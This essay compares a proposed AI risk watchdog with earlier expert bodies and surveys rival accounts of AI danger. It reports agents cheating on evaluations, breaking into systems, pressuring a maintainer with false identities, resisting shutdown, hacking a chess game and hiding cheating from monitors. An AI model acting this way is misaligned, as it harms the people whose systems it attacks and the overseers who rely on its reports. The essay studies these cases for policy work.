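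In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, pointed out how easily an enemy could destroy bombers on the ground. A hundred bombers on open runways may tempt an enemy to strike first, or their owner to launch in a panic, while the same number of missiles on submarines that nobody can find would do neither. An analyst who accepts this reasoning looks at how much of each arsenal would survive an attack, while one who thinks that armaments themselves cause wars looks at the total. The Bulletin started publishing before this argument had properly begun.

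UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, began with a theory that was sound at one end and uncertain at the other. Radiation scientists work with a dose-response curve, which relates the dose a person receives to the chance of harm. By 1955 they knew that large doses kill and that radiation causes mutations in animals. They did not know whether the very small doses that everyone received from fallout did any harm. On the simplest assumption, risk rises in a straight line from zero:

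extra risk = risk per unit of dose × dose

Suppose the risk of a fatal cancer is 5 per cent per sievert, roughly the figure that regulators use today, and a million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert. If risk is proportional to dose, there will be 50 extra deaths, but if doses below a tenth of a sievert are harmless, there will be none. The difference mattered a great deal to governments that were testing bombs, but the committee could start work without settling the question, because both theories require the same measurements of dose. Researchers still cannot directly observe the effect of the smallest doses, and regulators assume as a precaution that risk is proportional to dose.

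The IPCC could draw on physics that was almost a century old. Carbon dioxide traps heat that the Earth would otherwise send into space. Scientists express the effect as radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide the usual approximation is

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

where C₀ is the original concentration and C the new one. Doubling the concentration gives a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. Because other gases have forcings too, scientists can add them up in a single unit and compare the effects of cutting each one. The weak point was the next step, from forcing to temperature. In its first report, in 1990, the panel estimated that a doubling would eventually warm the planet by somewhere between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The upper figure is three times the lower one, but nobody who accepted the theory could read a rise in carbon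 dioxide as good news. Deterrence theorists never had that much agreement about a rise in the number of warheads.

### How experts come to share a theory

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, gave the standard definition of an epistemic community. It is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share:

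- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, from which they work out how policies would affect the outcome;
- standards for judging whether a claim is valid;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they apply to these problems in the belief that people will be better off.

Haas thought such communities matter most when governments are uncertain. Officials who faced a possible hole in the ozone layer needed someone to explain how ozone depletion worked and what would follow from each choice, not raw data they could not read or guesses about other governments' intentions. Experts who can do this become advisers, and some take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views outlast the original crisis. Haas added that the distribution of power between states still limits what experts can achieve.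 He also warned that a shared belief can have bad consequences, and cited research on the "cult of the offensive", the faith in attack that European armies held before the First World War.

Arms control is the most instructive case for AI because its experts could not test their theory. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so, as Adler points out, leaders' expectations depended on experts' models. Some of these experts were economists and mathematicians from RAND, and others were physicists who had worked in wartime laboratories and later advised the White House. Jerome Wiesner was staff director of a government study of defence against nuclear attack, and the work convinced him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life.

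Some members of the arms control community thought that international conflict came from clashing national interests, while others thought that weapons themselves were a serious cause of tension. Both groups still wanted arms control in the short term, and Adler treats the community as an alliance of factions that agreed on enough to oppose common rivals.

Their theory implied that building more missiles to defend cities was dangerous, because a country with a good defence might strike first and expect to shoot down most of the other side's weakened reply. Many American officers found such ideas odd, but the American government adopted them as the basis for negotiations. The ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

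Adler's history shows that experts can spread an untestable theory, but not that the theory was right. It is also unclear how often experts succeed. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes most research on the subject for looking narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Researchers who study only cases where experts prevailed will learn little about cases where ministers ignored them, though some of the studies that Haas introduced do compare countries with and without an active epistemic community.

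The AI field as a whole is not a community by Haas's definition. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) says there is not yet a scientific consensus on what AI is or what effects it can have. It cites the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's description of the earliest phase of a science, when researchers have many competing theories and no agreed ground rules. Members of each group below share beliefs about causes, but the groups disagree with each other about causes and often about what counts as evidence.

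### Loss of control through misaligned goals

In the first account, the danger comes from an AI system that pursues a goal nobody gave it. People who hold this view include Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots.

The mechanism begins in training, where developers often let an agent attempt a task many times and strengthen whatever behaviour earns a high score. The score only approximates what the developers want, so an agent may learn to get a high score without doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking.

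Bengio gave the shortest version of this account in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for a brief on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems. He said loss of control could follow from "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". In this case, the goal was to cheat on an evaluation, the agents were skilled enough to get around network restrictions, and several layers of security failed to stop them. On this account, all three conditions are necessary, so removing any one of them should prevent the harm.

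In passages that appear in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief also explains why greater competence might make an AI system more dangerous. A system that gives wrong answers through ignorance usually improves as it becomes more competent, but one with a misaligned goal becomes better at reaching that goal.

A watchdog that accepted this account would track each condition separately. For goals, it could record how often agents cheat, disobey an explicit instruction or hide their actions. For capability, it would test agents' planning and computer security skills. For the environment, it would need to know which networks and passwords agents can access, and who monitors the agents. At a February 2026 meeting summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio identified agents that work for long periods,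 hold credentials and interact with one another as an important new risk.

People who hold this account differ widely on how bad things are. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but says that stopping one incident does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents. Russell says that serious losses of control are already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if companies build AI as fast and easily as they can. This is a personal judgement, but he also names observations that would suggest a takeover is closer. In his view, the agents in the OpenAI incident mainly lacked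 a view of humans as obstacles and the ambition to take over completely. He also thinks that penalising cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly, so a fall in the number of cheats that developers catch could be a bad sign.

### Misuse by people

In the misuse account, a person has the harmful goal, and AI supplies skill or labour they lack. The key quantity is uplift, the difference between what someone can do with an AI system and what they could do with a search engine and textbooks. Researchers can estimate it by giving a task to two similar groups of people and letting only one group use the system. A watchdog would also want to know who has access to the most capable models, how easily users get past a model's refusals, and what attackers are doing.

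This account needs fewer new ideas than the previous one, since police and security agencies already consider people's intentions and means. It is harder to say whether a given skill raises or lowers the danger. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, whether an attacker or the software's owner.

The cause of an incident is not always obvious from the damage. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity exercise, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real projects or people, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. This would have been misuse if a criminal had told the agent to do it, but nobody had. American security agencies published voluntary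 guidance in October that separates these "control incidents" from actions that an adversary directs. The British testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so their figures are not a failure rate for ordinary products. Investigators found no resulting harm.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as an important but normal technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than as something like a new species. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications, and adoption, which is when people and organisations change how they work. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They argue that people and organisations will remain in control in the meantime, and that more and more human work will consist of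 controlling AI.

On this account, a watchdog should pay less attention to what a model can do in a laboratory and more to where organisations use it, what permissions it has and who supervises it. The danger falls as society becomes more resilient, because errors and attacks then do less damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They don't give probabilities, but say they have tried to make predictions that others can use to judge whether AI is behaving like one.

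The incidents of 2026 challenged this view, and its proponents responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with many security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they concede that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem and that thirty-year-old security practices will not be enough. Their cautious optimism depends on companies and governments funding research, turning the results into usable tools and making sure developers use them. This makes the view easier to test than it was in 2025, since a watchdog can check whether the funding and the tools appear.

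### Corporate power and present harms

Other critics think the word "misalignment" draws attention away from the companies. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that OpenAI's agents did what anyone should have expected, because their developers gave them a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced the rules weakly. These critics would rely on corporate liability, which requires no view about extinction. The UN Panel also discusses liability in its brief, but points to difficulties over causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to pay.

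*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the disagreement to definitions. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but its 2023 revision dropped those words. The UN Panel's report of July 2026 describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention objectives. Salvaggio's example is sycophancy, the tendency of some chatbots to flatter users. He objects to the statement that chatbots "developed" it, because companies strengthened the tendency in training and released the products anyway. A watchdog that adopted his view would examine where training data comes from, the conditions of the workers who label it, and which business decisions lead to bias or manipulation.

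The economist Daron Acemoglu takes a position between this one and the first. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he asks whose objectives AI should be aligned with, since the interests of the industry's leaders differ from those of American workers or people in poor countries. Yet he explains cheating much as Bengio does, saying that companies relentlessly train models to improve crude measures such as user approval and task completion rates. He sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control, and he would prefer companies to build narrow tools for particular fields.

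The two positions in the dispute over blame are partly compatible. A car can have faulty brakes because its maker cut costs, and investigators need to describe both the brakes and the decision. The UN Panel itself says in its brief that the agents' behaviour followed from deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment. Tucker and colleagues' objection about evidence is stronger. One OpenAI agent wrote that an attack was outside its intended scope but that its peers were doing it and it should continue. The Panel thinks notes like this suggest that agents knowingly break rules. Tucker and colleagues reply that a language model produces text that is plausible in its context, so the note is weak evidence of any intention. Members of a watchdog body would have to settle such questions before they could agree on how many cases of deception to record.

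### What longer tasks would mean

All of these people have seen the measurement in the UN Panel's July report that AI agents are improving at a rate of one doubling every four to seven months. The journalist Olivia Le Poidevin reported this as a doubling of task complexity, while eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* described it as a doubling of the length of task that agents can complete alone. Length is easier to measure than complexity. Researchers usually time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

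If that length is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose an agent can now manage tasks that take a person eight hours. If that length doubles every seven months, it will reach 86 hours in two years, or about two working weeks. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 512 hours, or about three working months. So even people who accept the measurement face a wide range of possible futures, and they also disagree about what the rise means.

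Bengio or Christiano would say that one of the three conditions has grown. If an agent had one chance in a thousand of exceeding its limits in each hour's worth of work, the chance would be 0.8 per cent over an eight-hour task and 40 per cent over a 512-hour task. These odds are invented, and better training might reduce them, but on this account they could also rise as agents get better at finding loopholes. Christiano would add that agents able to do long research projects could speed up AI research, which might shorten the doubling time.

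Someone worried about misuse would first ask what the tasks were. If they involved breaking into computers, a criminal could hand more of an attack to the agent and would need fewer skilled accomplices. If they were all ordinary programming, the rise would be little evidence of whether a novice could make a pathogen. It would also matter whether the public could use the agent and whether defenders got it earlier.

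Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that few businesses want an assistant that fails half the time. Salvaggio notes that they have made a similar objection to exams as a measure of ability, because a lawyer's job does not consist of answering bar exam questions. They would see longer tasks as a reason to invest in control, and they would look at how long companies actually let agents work unsupervised. A supervisor who reviews the work every eight hours has 64 chances to stop a 512-hour task. Those reviews help only if the supervisor can see what has gone wrong, which is why concealment matters so much to the other side.

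Tucker and colleagues would want to know who chose to build and sell agents that need less supervision, and who pays when one does damage. Acemoglu would be suspicious of the measurement, because if companies train agents to raise their completion rate, some of the rise may come from cheating.

| Account | What to watch | Inference from longer tasks | What would reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
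| Loss of control | Cheating and concealment, capability, access and monitoring | More concern, unless goals or safeguards improve as fast | Better training, stronger containment, perhaps slower development |
| Misuse | Uplift, access, actual attacks | More concern if the tasks are useful to attackers | Restricted access, stronger defences |
| Normal technology | Adoption, reliability, use of controls | Little by itself, but a reason to invest in control | Resilience, control tools, liability |
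| Corporate power and present harms | Company decisions, working conditions, who is harmed | More questions about who benefits and who is responsible | Liability, different business incentives, narrower products |

### Measurements that the accounts share

The four accounts in the table differ less in practice than they appear to, because people who hold any of them could use a good record of incidents. Eurasia Review suggests that each entry include the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what effects it had. If entries also showed who gave the instructions, readers worried about misuse could pick out the cases in which criminals gave them. If entries described the developer's precautions, a court could use them to assess negligence. The UN Panel also wants such a record, because no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise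 every pattern.

People who disagree about what makes AI dangerous could also agree to count cheating, provided that they counted actions. It is usually possible to check whether an agent deleted a log or changed its own score, but much harder to settle whether it "wanted" to deceive its evaluators. The Panel's brief already describes words such as "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour. Everyone would also like to know how well developers isolate the agents they test, although a loss-of-control theorist would treat good isolation as one of several defences and a critic of the companies would treat poor isolation as misconduct.

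The arms controllers worked together while holding different views of why nations fight. The UN Panel has room to do the same. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), its mandate is to document disagreements among scientists as well as consensus. It could publish one set of measurements with several interpretations. This would be honest but harder to turn into a public warning, because setting a single clock or grade requires deciding how much weight each interpretation deserves.

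Some measurements could help the two sides decide. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as normal technology, think control can keep pace with capability if companies invest in it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. A watchdog could follow developers that use the best known controls and record how often their agents evade those controls as tasks grow longer. If the rate stayed low for several years while investigators searched hard for hidden cases, Bengio's side would have reason to worry less. If it rose despite the investment, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why.

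## The objection that no adequate theory of AI risk exists

A watchdog body that publishes several interpretations of the same measurements assumes that at least one interpretation is good enough to use. Some critics doubt this because they think researchers have no adequate theory of AI risk. They conclude that such a body would have nothing to apply and that its founders should wait. Some say that nobody can derive a probability of catastrophe, and others say that the field has no agreed concepts or methods. Risk analysts point out that the techniques engineers use on reactors do not fit general-purpose AI. Other critics worry that a body set up too early would turn one school's opinions into official science. A few of the people who make these points have nevertheless asked for an assessment body.

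### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

The most detailed attack on such probabilities is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic by counting similar past events, by reasoning from a reliable model, or by having a good enough record to be trusted. They think none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

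An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call the reference class. Forecasters have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for an AI catastrophe. Most of the uncertainty is about whether companies will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, and none of these classes helps anyone judge either question.

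A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. AI forecasters have no such model, so some multiply a series of guesses. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6 per cent. Bates called this a radical claim in a contest whose range was 7 to 35 per cent, and warned that averages mislead when the guesses behind them span several orders of magnitude.

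That leaves judgement as the basis for estimating the risk. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters put it close to zero. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

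Comparing forecasters' track records proves little about whom to trust on rare events, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. A rival knows it too but never reports less than 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. The two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of coming out ahead on the logarithmic score, a standard measure that heavily penalises ruling out something that then happens.

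This overstates the difficulty. If both forecasters answer the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand questions are enough. If all the questions concern events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1 per cent, about a thousand are enough. A patient organiser could therefore find out who is good at judging rare events, but not whether someone who is good at judging rare bank failures is also good at judging AI takeovers. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this last point, which does not depend on the arithmetic.

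Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The two set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development would increase it, as they claim. The reply is fair, and the argument about the burden of proof has less force against a watchdog body than against a regulator, because a body that only publishes its judgement doesn't restrict anyone.

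Another reader argued that even a perfect forecaster would lack a baseline for AI risk. An astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. But companies make AI systems controllable as a normal part of making them worth buying, so any probability of AI catastrophe includes a guess about how people will respond. That probability would fall if a warning worked, and an observer could not tell whether the danger had shrunk or people had dealt with it.

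Policymakers also struggle to interpret these figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word "optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times smaller.

Their conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. They do not object to forecasting as an academic activity, and they think forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on the labour market, can help governments because people can check them once the predicted date arrives. A watchdog body would still have work to do even if it accepted nearly everything they say.

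### A field without a paradigm

People who study misaligned AI often call their own field "pre-paradigmatic", after the early phase of a science that Kuhn described. According to *Pre-paradigmatic*, an entry in an online wiki on the theory of agents, these researchers agree on a cluster of problems but not on the concepts and methods for solving them. In late 2022, Klee, a blogger who wanted an IPCC for AI forecasts, wrote that forecasters were building individual theories on few facts and, without shared models, could not even agree which facts were missing. He thought that if one of them had correctly predicted when human-level AI would arrive, nobody else would have believed it.

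The most instructive version of this criticism is *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (2025). It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without saying what would count as language or what else might explain the signs.

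The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's best-known long "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has a similar weakness, because researchers have a definition of scheming but no clear theory of what would be evidence for it. They ask for stricter methods because they take the danger seriously.

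The usual answer is that older bodies also started without a complete theory. By Klee's account, climate scientists in the mid-1980s had three widely known pieces of evidence: a record of rising carbon dioxide that began in 1958, a study of how much of the gas the oceans could absorb, and a 1956 model of its effect on temperature. The IPCC acknowledged in its first report, in 1990, that the warming so far was about as large as natural variation. A reader of Klee's post rightly objected that the IPCC had a better-defined question. Measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete are a rough counterpart to the carbon dioxide record, but there is nothing like the 1956 model for estimating how much harm an increase in that length would cause.

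The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a better precedent than the IPCC because it began publishing before anyone had a developed theory of deterrence. Founding a watchdog body for AI risk therefore need not wait for an adequate theory, but the body should claim less without one.

In the meantime, a watchdog body could map the disagreement. A minister learns very little from hearing that experts put the risk at anything from zero to 12 per cent, but would learn more from hearing which facts the experts dispute and which results would change their minds. The benefit may be limited, because in a follow-up study the organisers of the forecasting tournament traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. New evidence about AI will not do much to resolve those differences.

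Terrace's work is a more encouraging example. He had no complete theory of language, but he kept full records, asked what a more mundane explanation would predict, and changed his mind about a project he had hoped would succeed. A watchdog body could do the same with claims about AI agents before anyone has a general theory of their behaviour.

### Why established risk methods do not transfer

Engineers can estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first large-scale use of fault tree analysis. An analyst starts with an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Suppose a pump fails once in a hundred years and its backup fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If the two failures are independent,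 a reactor will lose both about once in 100,000 years.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explains why analysts cannot simply apply this method to AI. The method works only if they can list the ways a system might fail. They can do so for a reactor, whose parts have known functions, but not for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for purposes its developers never considered. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about aligning such models with human values, since nobody can list all their uses and outputs. AI failures can also be harder to notice than a broken pump, because a language model's wrong answer may look just like a right one.

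Analysts also cannot assume that the steps leading to harm are independent. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps and an attacker who uses AI has a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If one underlying skill decides all five, it could succeed 50% of the time. Jackson and colleagues expect AI capabilities to be highly correlated, because a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Yet most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Including the correlations in a model with ten parameters would require estimating 45 of them, mostly without data.

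The results also go out of date quickly. A fault tree for a reactor stays roughly correct until someone alters the reactor, but new AI models appear every few months, attackers change their tactics and defenders respond. Evaluations do not solve the problem because they measure what a model can do, and the harm also depends on who uses it and how well the target defends itself.

The hardest problem is validating the models. An actuary can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but no comparable records exist for AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to help people prevent the events that would produce them. The workshop's participants did not settle which standard of proof should apply instead. They suggested checking parts of a model, for example by running a randomised trial of how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the figure the analysts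 had assumed.

The reply that partial theories are enough for some harms holds within limits. Workshop participants thought that many of today's estimates were lower bounds, because analysts model only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound is enough for a warning, since finding one credible way for criminals to cause a billion dollars of damage establishes a danger. But finding that twenty possible routes are blocked does not rule out others.

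A watchdog body that relied on such estimates would find it much easier to raise the alarm than to withdraw it. This is a serious defect, because the body should also be able to announce that a danger has shrunk. It could partly correct this by reporting on one route at a time, since investigators can check a claim such as "this method of attack no longer works."

### One school's view as official science

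A new body has to recruit from the existing field of AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were concerned with human extinction, and describes the strong influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing such risks as a moral priority. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), some researchers and organisations restrict the field to catastrophes that future systems might cause. Narayanan and Kapoor think the typical member of this community holds a contested and rather alarmist position, and that governments owe it no special deference.

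The existing international reports have already attracted this criticism. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, accepts that the report's writers partly recognised that safety is more than a technical matter, but objects that they still treated it mainly as a problem for technical solutions. It connects this with the dominance of computer scientists. Bengio, a leading proponent of the loss-of-control account, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN Panel. If both bodies reach the same conclusion, readers may mistake it for two independent findings.

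Both bodies have tried to include other views. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The UN Panel's other co-chair is the journalist Maria Ressa, and the Panel's *Preliminary Report* covers much more than extinction, giving a good deal of space to children, human rights and neglected languages. One of its examples is a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

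A broad membership does not guarantee that readers will see where the members disagree. According to a disclaimer, the text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell from this whether half the Panel rejected a sentence about loss of control or nobody did. Signed dissents would answer the worry about official science better than a wider range of members would.

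A watchdog body could also be biased towards understating risk. Participants in the 2026 workshop saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI, but they recalled that governments had pushed the IPCC towards caution and that it had tended to understate the pace of climate change. They expected frontier developers to press for mild assessments of their own products.

Waiting for a mature theory would not keep the science neutral either, because companies may write the official version first. The United Nations' *AI explained* describes the evidence dilemma, in which proof may come too late to be useful. The European Union's code of practice already requires makers of the most capable models to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what the state of the art is. Without an independent body, companies set their own danger thresholds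 and choose how to measure them.

These replies defeat the argument for delay but not the warning about capture. When a body can't derive its judgements from settled theory, those judgements depend more on who its members are, and it should explain more fully to readers how the members reached them.

### Four tests of adequacy

Both sides tend to ask whether "a theory of AI risk" exists, as if one theory had to cover everything from fraud to extinction. It is more useful to take one kind of harm at a time and ask whether people understand it well enough for a watchdog's purposes. Four tests would show this:

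- **Observables.** Can investigators name something they could measure, and say which direction is bad?
- **Predictions that can fail.** Can they state in advance a result that would count against the theory?
- **Severity.** Can they rank events or outcomes from less to more serious?
- **Interventions.** Can they say which measures would reduce the harm, and why?

None of these tests requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The theory that radiation harm is proportional to dose passes all four at the doses researchers can study. Deterrence theory fails the test about predictions, yet governments negotiated treaties based on it. People can therefore act on a theory that fails one test, but experts should admit the failure.

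AI researchers most often neglect the test about predictions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes rules for the field, including preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and method before they see the data. A watchdog body could adopt the same rule for its own judgements.

| Test | AI-assisted cyberattack | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
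|---|---|---|---|
| Observables | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Predictions that can fail | Yes for single steps, hardly for total damage | For laboratory tasks only | Seldom so far |
| Severity | Yes for common attacks | In outline | For incidents, not for what they might lead to |
| Interventions | Yes | Some, whatever AI contributes | Containment, less clearly training |

### AI-assisted cyberattack

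The theory is strongest for cyberattack because security specialists had worked out much of it before AI arrived. They share a public catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, which lets them divide an attack into steps and ask how much AI helps with each. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 project that did this for several types of attack. Its analysts estimated AI's effect on the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. They found that AI helped attackers in every type, in some cases by letting them do things they could not do before, and in others by letting them do more of the same or letting in people with less skill.

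Researchers can test some of these claims through uplift trials with novice hackers. If the novices with the model did no better than those without it, anyone who had predicted a large effect would have to reconsider.

Claims about total damage are much harder to test. The main public databases of software flaws seldom record whether AI played a part in an attack, and estimates of the losses vary widely between sources. As more criminals use AI for routine work, investigators will also find fewer attacks made without AI to use as a comparison.

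A hospital can use the theory to decide what to fix first. Two teams of analysts may disagree widely about the annual damage and still agree that one defence is worth more than another. But they can't use the theory to put a figure on the worst case, such as a simultaneous attack on several countries' power grids, for which there is no record. The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* confirms that criminals use AI in attacks, and a watchdog body could reasonably publish regular judgements on how much AI helps them.

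### Biological misuse

A terrorist who wants to cause an epidemic has to obtain a pathogen, grow it, keep it alive and spread it. Researchers could ask how much AI helps with each step, as they do for cyberattacks, but they have no agreed catalogue of the steps. AI companies' own danger thresholds often rest on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which Jackson and colleagues think identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. One company could count saving a novice two weeks as meaningful uplift, while another might not.

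In July 2026 the UN Panel reported studies showing that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents. It also listed this subject among the areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, because nobody knows how large the risk is. The studies support the claim that the risk is growing, which is enough to justify more concern this year than last, even though they do not support an estimate of its size.

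An uplift trial with harmless laboratory procedures could prove a prediction wrong, but nobody can ethically run a trial of the whole attack. Inferring that someone who completed the procedure could cause an epidemic therefore depends on judgement and on experts' beliefs about how often such plots fail for other reasons.

The theory does better on severity and prevention. Epidemiologists can explain why a pathogen that spreads easily between people is more dangerous than a toxin that does not spread. Some precautions also make sense even if we don't know how much AI adds to the risk. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can make attacks harder by checking their customers and orders, whether the attacker uses a chatbot or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such policies, which are worth having even if the risk from AI is negligible.

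A watchdog body could therefore report that misuse is becoming easier and list the precautions that would help most, but it should not yet publish a probability of an attack.

### Loss of control

Many of the founders worry most about loss of control, but the theory behind it is the weakest of the three. Its proponents can name behaviors to look for, such as cheating, concealment and resistance to shutdown, but they and their critics disagree about what those behaviors mean. The UN Panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues examined similar experiments and found a less alarming explanation. Researchers had told a model both to solve as many problems as possible and to shut itself down, and it sometimes followed one instruction and sometimes the other. A model might waver in the same way, without seeming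 to threaten humanity, if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better.

They were more sceptical of some findings than others. In another experiment, language models played chess against a much stronger program, and OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games. They accepted this as hacking, but objected that the experimenters' definition also covered unexpected moves that might simply have been bad play. They also criticised studies that place a model in a fictional company and leave it little choice except blackmail. Such studies show what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it would do it in ordinary use.

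The incidents of 2026 answer part of this criticism, because the OpenAI agents and the British institute's test agents acted against real targets, not in an invented story. But both incidents began as cybersecurity tests in which the agents' job was to get past defences, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent doing someone's accounts will exceed its instructions.

The main weakness of the loss-of-control account is its predictions. A believer will see growing misalignment if agents cheat more, but if they cheat less, may say, as Christiano does, that they have learned to hide it. That explanation could be right, and it has some experimental support. Summerfield and colleagues describe work in which models monitored for cheating apparently learned to leave it out of their written reasoning. But if both a rise and a fall in detected cheating count as signs of misalignment, the number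 of cheats that developers catch cannot test the theory.

The remedy is to commit to an interpretation before collecting the data. Suppose a watchdog's investigators plant a hundred opportunities to cheat in realistic tasks, record every action in a log the agents cannot alter, and announce beforehand that fewer than two cases of hidden cheating would lower their concern. The threshold is arbitrary, and an agent might behave well only because it recognised the test. Even so, supporters and critics would have agreed in advance on how to interpret a result that one side would find uncomfortable, which few studies have offered so far.

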